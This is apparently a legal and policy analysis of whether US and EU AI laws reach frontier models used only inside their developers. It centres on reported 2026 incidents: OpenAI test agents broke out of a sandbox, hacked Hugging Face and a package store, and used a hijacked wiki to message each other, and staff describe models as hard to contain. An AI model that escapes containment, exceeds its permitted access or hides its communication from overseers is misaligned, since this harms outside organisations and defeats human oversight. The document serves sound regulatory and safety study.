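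The fourth category does not require an outside victim either, so the agents' earlier takeover of OpenAI's package store could also have qualified as a critical safety incident, though the same doubts about deception and catastrophic risk apply. OpenAI's responders discovered the takeover around 4 July. If it did qualify, California's deadline would have fallen around 19 July, two days before OpenAI's public announcement. A 72-hour deadline like New York's would have fallen around 7 July, the day OpenAI restarted its cyber tests.

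The state would have learned little from a report anyway. California's form requires the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a short description and whether the event involved internal use. OpenAI voluntarily published far more. The public could not have found out through a records request whether the company had filed a report, because these reports are also exempt. From January 2027, California will publish anonymised, aggregated figures each year.

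California may have a stronger case under the framework than under the reporting rule. A large developer that violates its own framework is liable for a penalty even if no reportable incident occurred. If OpenAI's decisions to let its tests continue in June and to restart them in July violated its framework, California could sue for that.

### The executive order on voluntary reviews

The federal government's main policy on frontier models is voluntary. President Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), told agencies to create a classified process for measuring models' advanced cyber abilities. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models".

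The order also told agencies to design a framework through which developers could work with the government. Morrison Foerster's *Trump Issues Executive Order Seeking to Promote Collaboration with AI Developers* gives the deadline as 1 August. Under the framework, developers could ask whether a model still "under development" is covered, then give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. Developers and the government would choose those partners together.

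The order therefore covers unreleased models and classifies them by their cyber capability. But the access period is counted back from a planned release, and OpenAI never intended to release its prototype, so there would have been no date to count from. The order also sets no rules for containing a model or switching off its safeguards during tests, and it rules out any reading that would make licensing or approval mandatory.

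### The export-control directive

On 12 June, ten days after the order, the Commerce Department required Anthropic to stop all access by foreign nationals to two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic had released both on 9 June, Fable 5 for general use with strong safeguards, and Mythos 5 with fewer safeguards to a small group of partners in defensive cybersecurity. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) explains that the directive covered people inside and outside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. The company could not verify users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for every customer.

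The government acted after learning that Amazon researchers had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that the method exposed some software flaws and, in one case, produced code showing how to exploit a flaw. Anthropic found that several weaker models could do the same. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that conclusion, but the government's letter gave no details of its concern. In CyberScoop's *Where's the Trump administration line on AI regulation?*, former White House official Jordan Rae Kelly defends the shift toward tighter control but does not think the administration has been clear about its position.

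The directive was an "is-informed" letter, which tells one company that it needs a licence for particular exports. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), Commerce relied on a power to set interim controls on emerging technology and on a rule about military-intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia. The law firm says those grounds had never before been used against every foreign person in the world.

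The letter named only Mythos 5 and Fable 5, both already released, so it did not restrict any unreleased model, but its legal theory could. Under the export rules, releasing controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States can count as exporting it to that person's home country, which is called a "deemed export". Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues that this rule fits customers badly. A customer sends a prompt and gets an answer without seeing the weights or source code, and regulators have traditionally treated such cloud computing as a service. Access to the weights probably does count as a release of technology, so the rule could apply to foreign employees who handle them directly.

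The government's legal position may therefore be stronger for a model inside a laboratory than for one on sale. The export rules also exempt software that has already spread widely, which gave Anthropic a plausible defence for Fable 5 but would not help a company with a secret prototype. Mayer Brown warns that a developer could need licences for foreign employees who build or maintain its AI systems, on a broad reading of the rules.

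Even so, export control is a poor tool for preventing accidents like the one in July, because it restricts access to a model by nationality. A team of only American citizens could run the same model with its safeguards off and a faulty sandbox without an export licence.

On 26 June, Commerce exempted certain trusted partners and Anthropic's foreign employees from the licence requirement for Mythos 5, but not for Fable 5. Anthropic meanwhile trained a new filter that blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases. On 30 June the government withdrew all the controls, and access resumed the next day. Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* quotes Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick confirming that Anthropic no longer needed a licence even for deemed exports.

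A customer with employees in Canada sued on 23 June, arguing among other things that Commerce had exceeded its powers. The government dropped the controls a week later, so it may never have to defend its legal theory in that case. The government could still send a similar letter to another company.

Officials also asked OpenAI, without ordering it, to limit the first release of GPT-5.6 to vetted partners, according to *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026). About two weeks after OpenAI announced the limited release, GPT-5.6 Sol took part in the Hugging Face breach during OpenAI's own test. The government's request had limited which customers could use the model but had not restricted OpenAI's own use of it.

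### Computer crime and negligence

The federal Computer Fraud and Abuse Act does not distinguish between internal and public models. Its main offences apply to a person who "intentionally accesses a computer without authorization". Some of these offences also cover damage that the intruder caused recklessly or without fault, but the access must still be intentional. Another offence covers knowingly sending code or commands with intent to cause damage.

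That wording fits a criminal who tells an agent to rob a bank, but it fits badly when a model acts without being told to. The law does not treat an AI model as a person, so it makes no difference that Opus 4.7 identified its target as real before carrying on. Prosecutors would have to show that a human had the intent, but OpenAI's staff meant their agents to attack practice targets in a closed environment.

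OpenAI's decision to restart the tests on 7 July looks careless and perhaps reckless, but being reckless about whether an agent might break into someone else's computer differs from intending it to. Courts sometimes treat people as knowing the truth if they deliberately avoided learning it, but misjudging a warning is not enough. The company would be in much greater legal danger if an employee had watched an agent enter a stranger's system and chosen to let it continue.

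The June executive order tells the attorney general to prioritise cases against anyone who "utilizes AI to illegally access or damage a computer", but the intent requirement still applies because a president cannot remove it from a statute.

Victims can also sue under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, usually if they have lost at least $5,000 within a year. They have to show that someone violated the act, and the act expressly bars claims under it for negligent software design. A company in Hugging Face's position would therefore probably do better with an ordinary negligence claim under state law.

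Negligence requires no intent. The victim has to show that the developer owed it a duty of care and failed to take reasonable care, and that this failure caused a loss that the law compensates. The warnings that OpenAI received in May and June would give Hugging Face good evidence of a failure to take reasonable care. A developer's published framework could also help show what precautions it considered reasonable.

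The type of loss could be a bigger obstacle. In the *Southern California Gas Leak Cases* (2019), California's Supreme Court held that local businesses could not recover purely financial losses caused by a gas company's alleged negligence, because they had suffered no injury or property damage. A hacked company's costs are mostly staff time, new credentials and rebuilt servers. Its lawyers would have to argue that damage to its systems or data counts as property damage, or that an exception applies.

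OpenAI could also argue that Hugging Face shared the blame, since the agents found working user credentials in a public dataset. That argument might reduce the compensation without defeating the claim. Responsibility would be harder to divide in the incidents involving Irregular, where one company supplied the model and another set up the faulty test. New York's RAISE Act expressly lets a large developer argue that someone else was responsible for the harm.

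The state AI laws still allow victims to sue for negligence but do little to help them do so. New York and Illinois bar private lawsuits for violations of their acts, so a victim there could not sue a developer simply for failing to file a report. A victim also has to know that something happened before suing, and the two organisations that Anthropic reached after its review had not noticed anything.

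## Does the EU AI Act apply to a model used only inside its developer?

The European Union's AI Act does not mention internal deployment, and lawyers disagree about whether it applies. The Act probably covers a model that a developer's European staff use for everyday work, but not one that the developer has only tested. The European Commission, which enforces the rules on the most powerful models, has so far said only that it will judge each incident separately.

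### Placing on the market and putting into service

The Act grew out of EU product safety law, and its duties start when a product reaches a market or a user. "Placing on the market" means first making an AI system or model available on the EU market in the course of a commercial activity, whether or not anyone pays. "Putting into service" means supplying an AI system for first use, to someone else or for the supplier's "own use in the Union".

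The Act treats a model as one component of a system, which also includes the software, interfaces and permissions that let the model do things. Under Article 2(1), the Act applies to a system once it is placed on the market or put into service, but to a general-purpose model only once the developer places it on the market.

This difference matters because the duties most relevant to autonomous cyber intrusion apply to providers of general-purpose models "with systemic risk", roughly the Act's term for frontier models. Article 55 requires these providers to assess and reduce severe risks, secure their models, and report serious incidents to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises them. In *Mythos, Project Glasswing and regulating catastrophic risk caused by AI models*, the law firm CMS sees little doubt that Claude Mythos Preview falls into this class, since the Act's recitals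 name offensive cyber ability as a systemic risk.

### The case for coverage

*Internal deployment in the AI Act* (Pistillo, 2026), a legal commentary, makes the most detailed argument that the Act covers internal deployment. Pistillo also co-wrote Apollo Research's report on the subject. The argument starts with the words "own use" in Article 3(11). A developer that lets its staff use a system has arguably supplied it for its own use, and the Act's definition of an AI system does not distinguish between users inside and outside the company.

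The developer can be based anywhere, but the use has to be "in the Union", a phrase Pistillo concedes is unclear. An American company that gives staff in a European office access to an internal system would seem to meet this condition, while one that limits access to staff in California might not.

"Placing on the market" could also include internal use. A 2023 EU regulation on deforestation treats use in a trader's own business as commercial activity, and the Commission's guidelines on general-purpose models list a model "used for internal processes" among their examples of placing on the market. Pistillo has doubts about this argument because it stretches the ordinary meaning of the phrase and leaves little difference between placing on the market and putting into service.

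Article 2(1) could bring an internal model under the Act in two more ways. The Act applies to "deployers" in the EU, meaning anyone who uses an AI system under their own authority, wherever the system was developed. It also applies to companies outside the EU if their system's output "is used in the Union". This could happen if, for example, a developer ran an internal system in the United States to automate its research and shared the results with European staff, who used them in their work.

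CMS considers a harder case, in which a model is unavailable in the EU but hacks computers there, and finds it unclear whether the Act applies. Calling the intrusion "use" of the model's output seems strained, because the victim does not use the commands that an intruder runs on its servers.

All of these routes except market placement lead only to the rules on systems. Pistillo relies mainly on Recital 97 to argue that the duties on models in Article 55 apply. (Recitals, the explanatory paragraphs before a law's articles, can help courts interpret the articles but cannot override them.) Under Recital 97, a model counts as placed on the market when its developer builds it into one of the developer's own systems and puts that system into service. Almost every internally deployed model would qualify, because a frontier model is not much use to a company until someone connects it to code, tools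 and data.

Pistillo adds that, under the opposite reading, the Act would perversely cover an in-house system built on a narrow, fairly weak model but not one built on the most capable models.

However, the same recital contains a serious obstacle, which Pistillo quotes only in a footnote. The duties on models do not apply when a developer uses its own model for "purely internal processes" that are not essential for supplying a product or service to others and do not affect people's rights. The example in the Commission's guidelines presumably has the same limits. Whether the Act covers an internal model may therefore depend on what counts as "essential".

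### The exclusions for research and testing

Article 2(6) exempts systems and models that a developer builds and uses for the "sole purpose" of scientific research and development. The Act does not define scientific research, but Recital 25 contrasts it with "product-oriented" research, which is not exempt once the system is in service.

Pistillo borrows from REACH, the EU's chemicals regulation, to separate scientific research from product research. Under REACH, scientific research happens in controlled conditions and with less than one tonne of a substance a year, while product research can extend to full-scale production. By analogy, the exclusion would cover a model that researchers deliberately train to misbehave in order to study the misbehaviour, but not a system that works out better ways to train the company's next commercial model.

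Pistillo admits that the analogy is imperfect. Some pure science is done on an enormous scale, as at the Large Hadron Collider. The EU's data protection law also defines scientific research broadly, to include privately funded work and technological development. Developers would no doubt prefer that definition, but even under it, research would have to be the model's "sole" purpose. A general-purpose model that helps with both experiments and customer contracts would still fall outside the exclusion.

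Article 2(8) is more useful to developers. It excludes from the Act "any research, testing or development activity" on a system or model before the developer places it on the market or puts it into service. Pistillo interprets this exclusion as ending when staff begin to use the system for their work. A developer could reply that internal use is still part of development, and that the exclusion lasts until a customer gets access. Under that interpretation, a model that the company never releases would be permanently exempt.

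The exclusion does not extend to testing in real-world conditions.

### A prototype under test and a model that writes code

The OpenAI prototype behind most of the Hugging Face breach was only being tested, so even Pistillo's reading would probably leave it outside the Act. Anselm Küsters of the think tank CEP argues in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident* that Article 2(8) exempts the test and that the reporting duty in Article 55 applies only to models on the market. The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* makes the same point about Article 55.

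One argument against applying the exclusion is that the test stopped being a laboratory test when the agents reached real servers. OpenAI could answer that it never chose to test anything on Hugging Face. A developer that deliberately gave a model open internet access, as AISI did, would have a weaker answer. MLex (2026), a regulatory news service, reports that it is unclear how the exclusion works when a model escapes. Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, told MLex that the Act cannot be read as creating a "regulatory black hole" once an experimental agent starts operating in the real world. That is a reasonable view of what the law should achieve, but it leaves open which words in the Act achieve it.

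Küsters also treats the breach as the work of one unreleased model, although GPT-5.6 Sol took part and was already on sale. If it was on sale in Europe, OpenAI already had duties for that model under Article 55, and its part in the breach could have been reportable whatever the prototype's status. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Hannes Bastians and Herbosch, 2026) concludes that the breach was reportable but that future incidents may not be. The same breach by the prototype alone would be harder to bring within the Act.

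A model that writes the company's code every day is much more likely to be covered by the Act. Mythos Preview did such work at Anthropic for six weeks before its announcement. On Pistillo's reading, the Act would have applied from the first day if any staff using the model were working in the EU. The model was in service as part of a system and was doing the job Anthropic intended. Ordinary programming at a commercial company cannot plausibly count as solely scientific research.

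Anthropic's best legal argument that the Act doesn't apply would be Recital 97's exception for purely internal processes. The exception would fit a model that only maintained the company's expenses software. It fits poorly if the model writes code that runs the company's products or trains their successors, because that work is arguably essential to what customers buy.

A developer might have a better defence if it kept an internal model away from its European offices until release, because it could argue that it had supplied nothing "in the Union" before then. If European staff used code that the model wrote outside the Union, the Act's rule on outputs might still cover the system, but it is less clear that the Article 55 duties would apply.

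### What the Code of Practice adds

The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, is voluntary and sets out how developers can meet their duties under the Act. OpenAI and Anthropic have signed it. Its safety chapter covers the period before release in much more detail than the Act does.

Signatories commit to assessing systemic risks "along the entire model lifecycle", which includes development. They may continue to develop or use a model only if they judge those risks acceptable. They must also consider whether a model could automate AI research, a risk that arises largely from internal use.

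Kwon and Casper say the duty to report serious incidents also applies throughout the model's life. The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* gives deadlines of five days for cybersecurity breaches and 15 days for serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment. If the agents' takeover of OpenAI's package store counted as a reportable breach, the report would have been due around 9 July under the five-day deadline, two days before the main intrusion at Hugging Face began.

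Signatories must give the AI Office the Code's most informative document, the "Model Report", only when they place a model on the market, though CMS notes that the risk assessment behind it has to be complete two weeks earlier. The report must describe how the company has used the model, including any use in developing or evaluating other models. It must also outline how the company plans to develop the model over the next six months, including with the help of other AI systems. The AI Office can therefore learn something about internal use from these reports, but mostly after it has happened.

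Kwon and Casper find that the main document for a model that stays internal is the company's general safety framework, which describes its approach at a high level. They also point out that developers decide for themselves which changes to a model are "material" enough to require a new assessment.

The Code cannot extend the Act's scope. Pistillo warns against confusing two questions: which duties apply early in the life of a model intended for the market, and whether any apply to a model that never reaches it. OpenAI had both kinds of model in July 2026. It was training Astra for release, so the early duties presumably applied if OpenAI meant to offer it in Europe. OpenAI may have had no duties under the Act for the prototype, even though that was the model breaking into other companies' servers. The distinction also gives a developer some reason to leave its release plans vague.

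### Enforcement since August 2026

The duties on general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, but the AI Office could not enforce them until 2 August 2026, about three weeks after the Hugging Face breach. The Commission can now fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Supplying incomplete information is one of the grounds for a fine. For the largest developers, this maximum is far higher than what the American states can impose.

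EU lawmakers amended the Act that summer but did not remove the uncertainty. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, was mainly meant to make the Act simpler to apply. It is dated 8 July, three days before the agents began running commands on Hugging Face's servers. The consolidated text of 27 July, reproduced in Eduverse's *Subject matter, scope, definitions, AI literacy*, still contains the research exclusions.

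In its clearest statement on the incidents, the Commission told MLex in September that internal use of a model, such as the testing by OpenAI and Anthropic, might count as placing it on the market. This goes further than Pistillo, who would exclude testing before internal deployment. But the Commission committed itself to very little by saying "might", and Sergey Lagodinsky, a German member of the European Parliament who helped negotiate the Act, objected that judging each case separately was "not enough for legal certainty". He thinks the Act would need updating if its exclusion for testing covers models that escape.

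By then the Commission had sent information requests to more than 30 AI companies. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported in October that the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over agents that had hacked outside organisations. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that both companies had already handed over documents voluntarily, but that the AI Office found these insufficient and sent formal requests.

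Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, did not name the companies but said the requests covered security, external evaluation and monitoring of how models are used. The security questions include whether models run in environments they cannot escape. The European Commission also called a special meeting of its scientific panel on 9 October to discuss incidents in which developers had lost control of models.

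OpenAI's reporting has been uneven. It told the AI Office about the Hugging Face breach and filed an incident report about a disused German-language wiki. Its agents had taken over the wiki for two months, filled it with about 18,000 posts, and used it to pass messages to each other. A Commission spokesperson confirmed the wiki report but would not say when it had arrived. The date matters because the takeover happened in the spring and Article 55 requires providers to report "without undue delay". Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* reports that OpenAI had filed no formal report on another incident, involving the software library RubyGems, although the AI Office knew about it.

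The wiki report does not show that OpenAI accepts the broad reading of the Act. act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* explains that, under the Commission's reporting template, filing a report is not an admission of wrongdoing. Neither OpenAI nor the Commission has said publicly whether the agents were running on a released model. The investigation may also leave open whether the Act covers models used only internally, because OpenAI and Anthropic both have models on the market and the AI Office can probably question them as providers of those models.

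## Why might internal models need rules of their own?

The American state laws and the EU AI Act both tie many of their duties to release, as safety law does for most products. METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025) compares this approach to crash tests for cars and choking tests for toys, which protect the people who will use the product. METR argues that a powerful AI model can hurt people while its developer is still the only one using it, though it accepts that the approach would suit AI if most of the danger came from malicious customers or mass adoption.

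That is one of five arguments for regulating internal models. Some support only the duties that already apply to public models, and others support heavier ones.

### Harm to people who never agreed to the risk

METR argues that a developer that runs a powerful model internally can impose large risks on people outside the company. It adds that these people have not agreed to the risks and, while the model is secret, do not know about them. METR concludes that developers should have to manage these risks, and tell the public how they do so, well before release.

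When METR published this in January 2025, the danger was mostly hypothetical. After the Hugging Face breach, Arnold and Llerena could point to real harm that OpenAI's models had done to an uninvolved company before OpenAI had finished testing them. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) made a similar point, that some of the riskiest behaviour can emerge during safety tests. The economist Alex Tabarrok, quoted in Mondaq's *When AI Becomes the Hacker*, called such harm "a classic externality", meaning that it falls on someone other than the company causing it. Companies tend to spend too little on preventing harm to others.

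Lack of knowledge is a better reason than lack of consent to regulate internal models differently, since a hospital that a criminal attacks with a public model never agreed to that risk either. METR gives the example of companies' internal image generators, which will produce a realistic picture of almost anything. People who know that such a tool exists can be suspicious of pictures that might otherwise fool them. Similarly, a company can prepare its network for a model that is on sale, but not for one it has never heard of.

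Opponents of new rules reply that the law already makes careless companies pay. In the Washington Examiner's *Sam Altman got caught trespassing* (2026), David Pearce argues that OpenAI is liable for Hugging Face's costs under existing law, even if it did no lasting damage, and that new regulation would mostly protect today's large AI companies from competitors. If Pearce is right, the prospect of damages should make developers careful at every stage, and internal models would need no special rules. The law professor Anat Lior makes the related point in Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026) that when a driverless car runs a red light, a court can infer fault from the event itself, without examining how the software reached its decision.

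This reply depends on unsettled law. *AI Gone Rogue* (Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish, 2026) treats it as an open question whether a company can be liable under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act when an autonomous agent does the hacking. According to the Independent Tribune's *When AI goes rogue*, no court has decided how to establish intent in such a case. An appeals court ruled on 5 August that Amazon was unlikely to win a claim under the act against Perplexity, whose AI agents had entered customers' Amazon accounts, but those agents were acting for human users. Negligence claims are more promising, though a victim may struggle to recover purely financial losses.

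Damages can also fail to make developers careful enough. *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2026) models a regulator that charges developers for the harm they cause. The charge fails to produce the best outcome if developers and the regulator disagree about the risk and the regulator cannot tell what developers believe. A developer who thinks an accident is almost impossible will take few precautions, however large the eventual bill. Under the paper's alternative, the regulator decides whether a model needs a sandbox trial before any public release. But the attack on Hugging Face started in a sandbox, so this scheme would also need rules about what happens in the sandbox.

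### More ability and fewer restraints

A developer has its best model before anyone else does, so its internal models will usually be at least as capable as its public ones. The developer also has reasons to run internal models with fewer safeguards and wider permissions. If greater capability and looser restrictions both add to the danger, an internal model is more dangerous than its public counterpart and needs stricter control. Arnold and Llerena make this argument, as do Stix and colleagues.

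Internal models do seem to be more capable than public ones. Stix and colleagues note that OpenAI had GPT-4 for six months before releasing it. In the Axios report *AI employees sound alarm*, Mills (2026) writes that Anthropic and OpenAI both have unreleased models far more powerful than anything they sell. An Anthropic mathematician used one of them, a research version of Claude, to prove the Riemann hypothesis, which had been unsolved for more than 150 years. Arnold and Llerena think the gap may widen as companies use their models to speed up their own research.

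Stix and colleagues reason about safeguards mainly from incentives. Safeguards often make a model less useful, so staff who want the most from it have a reason to weaken them. A company also risks less damage to its reputation when no customer sees the model fail. An internal model might also have permission to change its own training code or the systems that monitor it, and it could write code faster than people can review.

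Stix and colleagues admitted in 2025 that much of this was speculation, but there is more evidence now. *'We can't trust them completely'* (Gioino, 2026) reports a briefing in which Alan Chan, a researcher at the think tank GovAI, said that models inside the companies "haven't necessarily gone through a bunch of safety testing". Chan thought that running models with cyber safeguards off was potentially a factor in some of the recent incidents, but did not name any of them. The companies' own accounts of the 2026 incidents are stronger evidence that safeguards were missing.

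One reply is that an internal model has few users, all known to the company, while a public model reaches far more people who might misuse it. METR itself says that testing before release prevents many harms of this kind, such as customers using a model for cybercrime. A poorly guarded model used by a few hundred vetted employees could easily do less damage than a well-guarded one available to millions of strangers.

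This reply is convincing about deliberate misuse, though employees can be malicious too. Stix and colleagues describe a rogue employee who tampers with training data to plant a backdoor, which passes from each model to its successor. The reply is much less convincing about autonomous intrusion, where the danger depends more on how many agents are running than on how many people have access. The prototype that attacked Hugging Face had only a few human users.

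Another difficulty is that companies also run released models internally without the usual safeguards, as OpenAI did with GPT-5.6 Sol. Two works define internal use to include such cases. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) covers any model that carries out "privileged tasks" inside the company, such as AI research, producing training data or maintaining core infrastructure, even if outsiders can also use it. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (2026) includes a released model if the company's own version has enhanced capabilities, expanded access or reduced filters. If these definitions are right, the argument supports stricter rules for certain uses of a model, whether or not the developer has released it.

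### Regulators cannot see internal models

Regulators can learn about a public model without the developer's help, because users complain, researchers test it, journalists write about it and competitors look for its faults. Kwon and Casper point out that an internal model produces no such signals, so regulators know only what the company chooses to tell them. This is an argument for requiring developers to disclose more about internal models than about public ones, since an authority can't enforce rules on a model it doesn't know about.

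Kwon and Casper add that a regulator may be unable to fix this by asking the company for information. A regulator normally has to establish that an activity falls within its jurisdiction before it can demand information, check compliance or punish violations. Whether an AI law applies to a model may depend on how much computing power the developer used to train it, what it can do and whether anyone is using it. For an internal model, only the company has those facts, and the regulator cannot demand them until it has established jurisdiction.

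The proposed federal Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act would require developers of advanced systems to hand over code, training data and model weights "on request", but officials would need to know whom to ask. Kwon and Casper think a company could ignore these requirements for an internal system for years. The government would find out only if an employee reported it or the company released the system.

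In practice, the circle is probably easier to break than it sounds. Few companies can afford to train a frontier model, most of them are well known, and a registration requirement like New York's should identify the rest. But registering companies does not reveal their prototypes, so developers would also have to declare individual models.

Outsiders can sometimes detect what an internal model does. Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself, though it could not tell whose model was responsible. But the public knows about most of these cases because developers chose to publish them. Mackenzie Arnold of LawAI, a legal research organisation, said at an event it co-hosted that voluntary reports from AI companies "have proven insufficient" and called for mandatory incident reporting.

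A more serious objection is that disclosure can do harm. Charnock and colleagues, who favour disclosure, warn that figures on how much computing power a company devotes to internal models could reveal its strategy and push competitors to speed up their own work. They add that details of the company's safeguards could help an attacker, or a misaligned model, get around them. METR also concedes that keeping a model's existence secret gives the model some protection.

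Charnock and colleagues would publish only summaries and give the sensitive details in confidence to regulators and trusted outsiders. This has some precedent. David Rein, who works at METR, spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's system for monitoring its internal agents and found several new vulnerabilities. That is good evidence that outside scrutiny finds problems a company has missed, but the test happened only because Anthropic agreed to it.

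Access may not be enough either. Investigators used AI tools to review the records of the Hugging Face attack, and Chan called those tools "super, super unreliable". Governments can also be secretive about their own oversight. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported in September that the White House had finalised its voluntary testing framework in August without publishing it. According to Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026), it was still unclear in October which models the framework covered. The public therefore cannot tell how much federal officials learn about internal models.

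### Rules that reward keeping a model inside

If a developer's duties begin when it releases a model, the developer can avoid them by not releasing it. An unreleased model can still be very valuable because it can do the developer's own work. Kwon and Casper conclude that rules based on release may keep the most capable systems inside companies, where oversight is weakest.

Stix and colleagues explain why a company might want to do this anyway. AI researchers are an AI company's scarcest and most expensive staff, and a model that could do their jobs might be worth more to the company than the revenue from selling access to it. Keeping the model private would also prevent competitors from using it to catch up.

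For now, though, companies need customers. A transparency report costs very little compared with the revenue from a frontier model, so it is hard to believe that any developer has withheld a model to avoid writing one. A rule that could stop a release would create a much stronger incentive to withhold models. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that Senate negotiators want the government to have that power. If it applied only to releases, a developer could keep using a blocked model internally.

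A rule that keeps models too dangerous for the public inside the company makes sense if they are safe there. In November 2026, Mills reported that many employees of Anthropic and OpenAI doubted that they were, citing more than two dozen people familiar with the companies' internal debates. These people said that many staff no longer believed their strongest unreleased models could be released safely, and that the models had become difficult, perhaps impossible, to contain or control in internal tests. Some insiders think researchers can solve the problem, while others want the companies to stop training new models entirely.

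According to Mills, staff have also debated whether to reserve future frontier models for internal use. In one version, outsiders would benefit through products in fields such as science and mathematics. The company could then sell the model's work without selling access to it, and a law that applies only once outsiders get access might never cover the model.

The sources are anonymous, and some may be trying to win an argument inside their companies. But the companies do not dispute the account in the replies that Mills quotes. OpenAI's spokesperson said that the company had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Unless OpenAI also restricts its own use of the models, slower releases would mean longer periods of internal use. Anthropic's spokesperson said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that the company's responsibility begins in training and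 covers its own use of its models. The spokesperson also said that Anthropic had delayed part of a recent model's training to improve security.

Although Anthropic was not asking for regulation, lawmakers can hardly assume that keeping a model internal makes it safe when a leading developer doesn't think so.

### Models worth stealing

A thief who copies a model's weights escapes all the developer's safeguards. The most capable internal models are therefore attractive targets, and competition gives companies a reason to put speed ahead of security. For these reasons, METR argues that security requirements should begin long before release, as do Kwon and Casper.

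METR adds that the risk of theft is harder to undo than other risks. A company can end the danger from using a model by withdrawing it from the public or telling staff to stop using it internally. But someone could still steal the weights for as long as the company keeps them, even if nobody is running the model. Stix and colleagues name foreign governments, terrorists and competitors as possible thieves. They also note that an intruder could leave the weights in place and secretly run jobs on the company's computers.

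Good protection is expensive. Kwon and Casper's list includes development systems with no internet connection, strict limits on who can use a model, special hardware to prevent copying, staff monitoring, and checks on every supplier's technology. These measures all slow research, which matters because a company that gets a powerful model working first can use it to move further ahead.

The theft of an internal model may harm the public much more than the company that built it, so the company's interest in guarding its most valuable property may not be enough to protect everyone else. If a criminal group stole a model that can break into hardened networks, the developer would lose some of its lead, while hospitals and banks would have to deal with the attacks.

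Closed public models can be stolen too. Their customers never receive the weights, so a thief has as much reason to steal them as to steal the weights of an unreleased model with the same abilities. Security rules should therefore depend on what a model can do and whether its weights are secret. If anything, internal models need less publicity, because thieves could use a public register to learn what to look for.

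### Equal duties or heavier ones

Kwon and Casper mainly want lawmakers to extend existing duties to internal systems. They argue that a system used internally should face the same security and safety requirements as a comparable system on sale. They do not see this as a new burden because developers already meet those requirements for their products. Toh (2026), in *The Conversation We Need to Have About Regulating AI*, also wants safeguards to cover both public releases and risky uses of advanced models "behind closed doors".

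Three of the arguments support starting duties before release, but not making them stricter than the duties that apply afterward. Two of them are that outsiders could be harmed before release and that a model could be stolen. The third, about incentives, even counts against stricter duties, because a developer that faced more obligations for internal use than for release could escape some of them by releasing a dangerous model early.

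Internal models are hidden from outsiders, which justifies heavier rules for them, at least for reporting. Users and researchers provide much of the information about a public model at no cost to the regulator. To learn as much about an internal model, the regulator would need its developer to report that it exists, what it can do and how staff are using it. These reports would have to be regular, because an internal model may change constantly and has no launch date to prompt a report. Arnold and Llerena also favour periodic reports because they remove the pressure to rush an assessment before a launch.

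The best case for placing heavier duties on developers of internal models is that these models can have weaker safeguards. When a developer switches off refusals and gives a model attack tools, it removes protections that a public version would have. It is reasonable to expect the developer to add other protections in their place, such as stronger containment and live monitoring by people who can stop the test. Klonick (2026) reaches a similar position in *The AI That Hacked Its Way Out* without assuming that the models are unusually dangerous. Klonick sees OpenAI as an ordinary company that cut corners, and wants mandatory incident reports, independent audits of containment and testing, liability for harm to third parties, and security standards for internal attack tests.

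Such duties would fit the evidence from 2026 better than a rule for unreleased models, because that rule would not have covered GPT-5.6 Sol. They would not apply to an unreleased model that summarises meetings with its safeguards on.

Public models need some rules that would make little sense inside a laboratory. Because many more people could misuse these models, their developers have to train them to refuse harmful requests, watch for suspicious accounts and sometimes check who a customer is. Applying all of these rules to internal models would rule out capability evaluations that depend on switching refusals off.

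## What would separate rules cost research?

Rules for public models mostly apply after researchers have finished a model, while rules for internal models would apply during the research itself. Developers, cryptographers, security professionals and critics of AI regulation have all objected to restrictions of that kind. Their case is strong against rules that limit what researchers may study, but much weaker against rules that limit which outside systems a model can reach during the research.

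No American law yet specifies how developers must run dangerous tests. The evidence on how much separate rules would hinder research therefore comes from restrictions that companies adopted themselves or that officials reportedly requested in private.

### Measuring what a model can do

Testers reduce safeguards to see how much a model can do, and OpenAI gave this reason for running ExploitGym without the filters on its public products. OpenAI uses the results to decide which safeguards a model needs before release. If a law required tests to use the same safeguards as public models, the developer would have to guess what the model could do without them, and criminals might discover those abilities before the developer did.

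This is a good argument against forcing models to refuse during tests, but not against monitoring them. A monitor that reads a model's reasoning and alerts a person to an attack on an outside company need not affect the model's score. Since the breach, OpenAI has required such monitoring whenever a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools in reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) or in evaluations. For the most severe alerts, staff are supposed to pause the activity unless they establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. A law requiring the same would add little to OpenAI's costs.

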